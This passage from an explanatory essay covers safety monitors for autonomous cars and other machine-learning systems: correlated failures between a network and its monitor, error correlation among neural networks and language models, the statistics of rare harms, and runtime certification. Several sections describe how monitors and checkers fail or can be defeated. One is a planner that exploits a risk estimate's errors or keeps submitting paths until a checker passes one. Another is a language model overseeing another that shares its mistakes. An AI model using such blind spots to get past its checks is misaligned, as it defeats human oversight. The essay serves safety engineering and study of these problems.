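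Ordinary tests could easily miss this. The car meets three obstacles a minute. Even if the brake works perfectly whenever the network does, it now fails on an average of 0.2 of them, or about 7%. Engineers who tested the brake by itself on a random mix of obstacles would measure a success rate of 93% and see little reason to doubt the assumed 95%.

When a machine and its monitor share a sensor, a set of training data or an assumption, one fault can make both fail. Engineers call this common-cause failure. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) describes a monitor that receives the same inputs as the network it checks. If mud hides a pedestrian from the camera, neither can detect the pedestrian. Separate sensors can still share a clock. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists timing mismatches between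 sensors as a fault. A car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second. If a lidar's time stamps are late by that much, the camera and the lidar put the same pedestrian in different places, although each passes its own health check.

For software, an obvious remedy is to have different people write separate versions. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. In 1984 the researchers ran the programs on a million test cases, and 23 of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs had failed independently at their observed rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases.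 They did so in 1,255, and in two of those cases eight programs failed at once.

About half the faults turned up in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. One program failed 37 times because of this mistake, and another failed on the same 37 occasions. When the researchers asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the programmers gave very similar answers. Knight and Leveson caution that the result comes from one small problem and may not extend to others.

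Neural networks share errors too. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten letters and small photographs, and measured how strongly their errors were correlated. A correlation of 1 means both networks always fail on the same images, and independent errors have a correlation of 0. Even with different training images, designs and starting points, the correlation was 0.58 for the letters and 0.65 for the photographs. Separating the training data reduced the correlation most, while changing the design made almost no difference.

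If each network fails with a small probability *p* and the correlation is ρ, the chance that both fail is about

ρ*p* + *p*²

Suppose each network misses one pedestrian in 10,000. If their errors are independent, both miss one in 100 million. If their errors have a correlation of 0.01, both miss about one in a million. At a correlation of 0.58, both miss about one in 17,000, so the second network adds very little.

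Gottschalk and colleagues could train networks to make uncorrelated errors, but the networks then became less accurate. Giving each network a different view of the same object worked better, though the errors were still far from independent. The study used very simple images, so its figures may not apply to a camera paired with a radar.

Language models, which some robots use to plan their work, tend to share more errors as they improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found a similar trend as models become more capable. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) used 15 models to test whether one model can check another better when the checker's internal activity is read instead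 of its written answers. Reading the internal activity reduced the share of false claims on which both models wrongly agreed from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because it was more accurate. The errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers, at 0.28 against 0.25.

Safety engineers therefore advise building a monitor with its own sensor and a different method. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a car that follows this advice. A neural network drove, while a separate monitor used lidar and conventional software to detect obstacles and brake. They saved the network at five stages of training and measured what share of its crashes the monitor prevented at each. The monitor helped every time, but by different amounts. These are the results for two of the stages in heavy traffic:

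| | Earlier network | Later network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The later network drove better, but the car as a whole crashed 18% more often. Training had mostly removed crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway, and the remaining ones were harder for the monitor to prevent. An engineer who assumed that the monitor was still as effective as before would have underestimated the later car's crash rate by 39%, averaged over all traffic conditions. The simulated car crashed every few kilometres, and Terrosi and colleagues present their result as proof that a better network can make the whole car crash more often. They make no claim about how common this is.

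A measurement of how well a monitor complements a network is valid only for the version of the network that was tested. Engineers have to test the two together after every round of training, which takes far more work than testing them separately. They can also look for shared failures by deliberately damaging recorded data. Possenti and colleagues have published 94 routines for damaging camera, lidar and radar recordings, partly because public datasets contain plenty of bad weather but few hardware, calibration or software faults. Such tests can reveal monitors that duplicate each other. Using damaged images of runways, Dario and colleagues found that their internal monitor contributed almost nothing once the image monitor was running.

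### Harms that nobody listed

A risk estimate adds up the harms in a model, so a harm that nobody included counts as zero. The car in the ReSonAte test had one hazard in its model, a collision with something in the road. Dragging a person after a collision or blocking an ambulance would not have changed its estimate.

Certification, in which an independent body checks that a machine complies with regulations, has the same weakness. Fisher, Collins and colleagues, in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, point out that certification often assumes a finite list of hazards that engineers can identify beforehand and that won't change during the machine's life. They doubt this holds for complex autonomous machines.

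The quantitative risk norm partly closes the gap by listing consequences instead of causes, so it covers hitting a kangaroo even if nobody thought of kangaroos. But engineers also have to estimate how often each type of incident will happen, and that estimate leaves out unknown causes. Identifying the relevant risk factors and combining them into a boundary between safe and unsafe situations is an unsolved problem, according to Schneider and colleagues.

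A detector for unfamiliar inputs can help if a new hazard looks unfamiliar, but many hazards don't. For example, a car that stops in front of a fire station may receive ordinary images while a fire engine waits behind it.

Wider margins can work even when nobody recognises the hazard. A car that can always stop within the distance it can see will stop for a kangaroo or a fallen ladder, as long as it detects that something is there. The same margin covers both because the remedy for both is to stop. It would not have helped the woman under the Cruise car, who needed the car to stay still. Wider margins also reduce the performance gains that dynamic risk management is meant to provide.

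Engineers can add a hazard to the model after field reports reveal it. How much this helps depends on how many unknown hazards there are. Suppose 1,000 vehicles drive nonstop, about 8.8 million hours a year, and unknown hazards cause one serious injury per 10 million hours. If ten hazards contribute equally, fixing each one removes a tenth of the risk. If 10,000 contribute equally, engineers could fix the cause of every injury for a century and remove less than 1% of the risk.

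Companies can learn faster from milder surprises, which happen more often. The Good–Turing estimate is a statistical rule for estimating how likely the next event is to be of a new kind. The chance is roughly the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once, divided by the total number of events. If a fleet has reported 10,000 unexpected stops, and 50 causes have occurred only once, the next stop has about a 1 in 200 chance of having a cause not yet on record. The rule doesn't estimate how dangerous the new causes are, and it covers only surprises that somebody noticed.

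No amount of reporting can prove that a list of hazards in an open world is complete, so engineers can only make unforeseen hazards rarer and less harmful.

### Harms too rare to count

Suppose a fleet drives *n* hours without seriously injuring anyone. If the true rate of serious injuries were λ per hour, the chance of this would be e<sup>−λ*n*</sup>, which equals 5% when λ is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this value the 95% upper bound on the rate, because at any higher rate the chance of no serious injuries in *n* hours would be less than 5%.

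To support a claim of 1 serious injury per 100 million hours, a fleet needs to run for 300 million hours without a serious injury. A thousand vehicles running nonstop would take about 34 years to do this. If one injury happens, the requirement rises to about 474 million hours, or 54 years. A fleet of 100,000 vehicles could finish the 300 million hours in four months, but only by putting 100,000 unproven vehicles among the public. Strictly, the count also starts again whenever the company changes the software.

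The same arithmetic limits how well anyone can check a car's estimate of its own risk. Suppose the car's software estimates 1 serious injury per 100 million hours in light rain, and the true rate is ten times higher. The fleet would drive an average of 10 million hours in light rain before the first serious injury, and that one injury would be only weak evidence that the estimate was wrong.

Aviation has an even stricter target for catastrophic failures, typically less than 1 per billion flight hours. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA argued that statistical testing cannot show that software meets such a target. Redundancy would make the target testable if programs failed independently. Two programs that each fail in 1 hour out of 32,000 would then fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours, and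 engineers could test each program in a reasonable time. But Butler and Finelli conclude that no experiment can establish independence at this level, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to justify assuming it.

Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how much data it would take to test the perception software of a car in Germany. In their most favourable case, a direct test would require people to label 1.5 trillion images at a cost of €1.16 trillion, a third of the country's economic output in 2019. Two independent networks would need only about 52 million images. With a correlation of 0.01 between the networks, far lower than any the researchers measured between ordinary pairs, they would need 37 billion. Showing that the correlation is low enough to justify the smaller test would take about as much data as the direct test.

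In 1993 the software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that someone who knows nothing useful about a program's failure rate, and then sees it run for *n* hours without a failure, should expect only about an even chance of another *n* hours without one. A failure-free record therefore supports predictions over a period of about the same length. Claiming more requires other evidence.

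Engineers usually have some, such as an analysis of the design or experience with earlier versions. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Strigini and others have applied to automated vehicles, uses only the beliefs that an assessor can defend and assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose the assessor begins with confidence θ that the injury rate is at most ε, a very low figure, and wants to show that it is at most *p*, which is higher. The worst case that fits this belief is that a good design has a rate of exactly ε and a bad one has a rate just above *p*, because these are the hardest to tell apart. After *n* hours without an injury, the assessor's confidence that the rate is at most *p* is at least

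θe<sup>−ε*n*</sup> / (θe<sup>−ε*n*</sup> + (1 − θ)e<sup>−*pn*</sup>)

If *p* is 1 in 100 million per hour, ε is 1 in a billion and the assessor wants to reach 95% confidence, the formula gives these results:

| Confidence before any driving | Hours needed without an injury | Time for 1,000 vehicles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 327 million | 37 years |
| 80% | 173 million | 20 years |
| 90% | 83 million | 9.5 years |
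| 95% | none | none |

An assessor who starts out 90% confident saves nearly three-quarters of the 300 million hours of driving, while one who starts at 50% needs slightly more than 300 million. Somebody who is already 95% confident needs no driving at all, so critics of a safety claim should look closely at the initial figure. No sensor or computer will change this arithmetic, but ordinary engineering work can reduce the driving required by producing better evidence about the design.

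### Who checks the monitor

A monitor needs evidence that it works, and so does any second monitor that checks the first. The evidence also has to cover false alarms. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) observes that a monitor that warns about every input would make a neural network safe but also make it perform badly.

Designers can end the chain of monitors with a simple, verified part, as in Simplex. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, analysed systems in which a complex channel works alongside one so simple that it may contain no faults at all. The system is safe as long as either channel works. Suppose the complex channel fails once in 10,000 demands, and engineers are 99% confident that the simple one is perfect. The system can fail only if the complex channel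 fails and the simple one is imperfect, so its chance of failure is at most

1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1 in a million

This calculation doesn't assume that the channels fail independently. As Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues note in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, engineers can't just multiply the failure rates of two ordinary channels. A situation that defeats one is often difficult for the other. A perfect channel avoids this problem because no situation is difficult for it.

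The 99% is still a judgement. Doubts about the two channels may also be connected, for instance if both channels depend on the same specification. Littlewood and Rushby derive a cautious bound for such cases that requires estimating only three quantities. "Perfect" also means only that a channel meets its specification. An emergency brake may flawlessly follow the rule "brake if the radar detects an obstacle within stopping distance", and the car may still hit something that the radar doesn't detect.

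### Planning against the estimate

A different problem arises when the car's planner uses the risk estimate to choose a path. Suppose it compares 1,000 paths through a junction. For 990 of them, the true risk is 10 units and the estimate is correct. The other ten pass close to a parked lorry, and somebody may step out from behind it. Their true risk is 50, but the model leaves out people hidden by lorries and estimates it at 2. The estimate is correct for 99% of the paths, so it would do well in a test on randomly chosen ones. But the planner chooses the path with the lowest estimate, which is always one of the ten dangerous ones.

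Random errors have a similar effect. If all 1,000 paths have a true risk of 10, and the estimates scatter around it with a standard deviation of 2, the lowest estimate will typically be about 3.5. Comparing more paths lowers the lowest estimate further without making the car any safer.

Training could also teach a network to drive in ways the monitor misjudges. Terrosi and colleagues ask whether training the driving network on the monitor's alerts would make the monitor even less effective, and leave the question for later research.

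Engineers can test the estimate on the paths the planner chooses, and use a separate estimate to check the final choice. The separate check is much less useful if the planner can keep submitting paths until one passes. If the checker accepts 1% of dangerous paths, and its errors are independent, a planner that submits 100 dangerous paths has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The car could switch to its fallback after two or three rejections, although it would then stop more often.

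### Certification during operation

Schneider and colleagues name John Rushby, Littlewood's co-author, as one of the first researchers to propose doing part of certification while the machine is operating. Rushby called this "just-in-time certification" and later "runtime certification". A safety argument depends on assumptions, for example that the brakes respond within half a second. He proposed that monitors check these as the machine runs, so engineers don't have to prove beforehand that the assumptions will always hold.

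A dynamic safety case extends this to the whole argument, and software updates the argument's claims as conditions change. One claim in the framework built by Hartsell and colleagues is that the residual risk from each hazard is below its limit. The software recalculates the risk during operation and can mark the claim invalid when the risk exceeds the limit. Their simulated car would then stop, and their underwater vehicle would surface.

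In what Fisher and colleagues call self-certification, people certify the machine, and the machine then checks whether it is still within the certified limits. If it is about to leave them, it tries to keep the problem from getting worse, but it can't issue itself a new certificate. The software compares a safety model, which engineers extract from the original safety argument, with a self model that describes how each part should behave. It also has models of its tasks and of how it should interact with people.

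One example is an unmanned aircraft that has to report its status to the ground at least once a second. If its antenna is damaged, the monitor reports that the aircraft can no longer meet this requirement, because according to the self model, an aircraft without a working antenna can't send anything. The decision-making software then looks for a way around this. The antenna may have lost only its ability to receive, or the aircraft may have another way to send its status. If nothing works, the aircraft makes an emergency landing.

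Fisher and colleagues expect engineers to write the first such monitors by hand, because safety arguments are long, informal documents that software can't easily turn into checks. Better tools could solve that problem, but the machine would still take its limits from the original certificate. If the certificate assumes a braking distance that is too short, a car can stay within every certified limit and still be dangerous.

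Only evidence from outside the model can expose such an error. Safety engineers can attach a measurable indicator to each claim in a safety case and let outsiders track it. Suppose a company claims that its cars fail to detect a dirty lens at most once in 1,000 hours of driving. A fleet that drives 100,000 hours a month should then have no more than about 100 such failures a month. If inspectors find 300 in a month's recordings, they know the claim is wrong, whereas detecting the error from injury rates might take decades.

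The inspectors need recordings that the monitor didn't select. If a car saves images only when its monitor raises an alarm, it keeps no record of the dirty lenses that the monitor missed. The company also has to hand over the recordings, including any that make it look bad.

Adding more internal checks can't free a machine from its dependence on outside evidence, because each check relies on models and sensors that somebody else has to validate. Engineers do have some control over how much there is to validate. People can fully inspect a few hundred lines of braking software before a car leaves the factory, but they have to keep testing a neural network for as long as it is in use.
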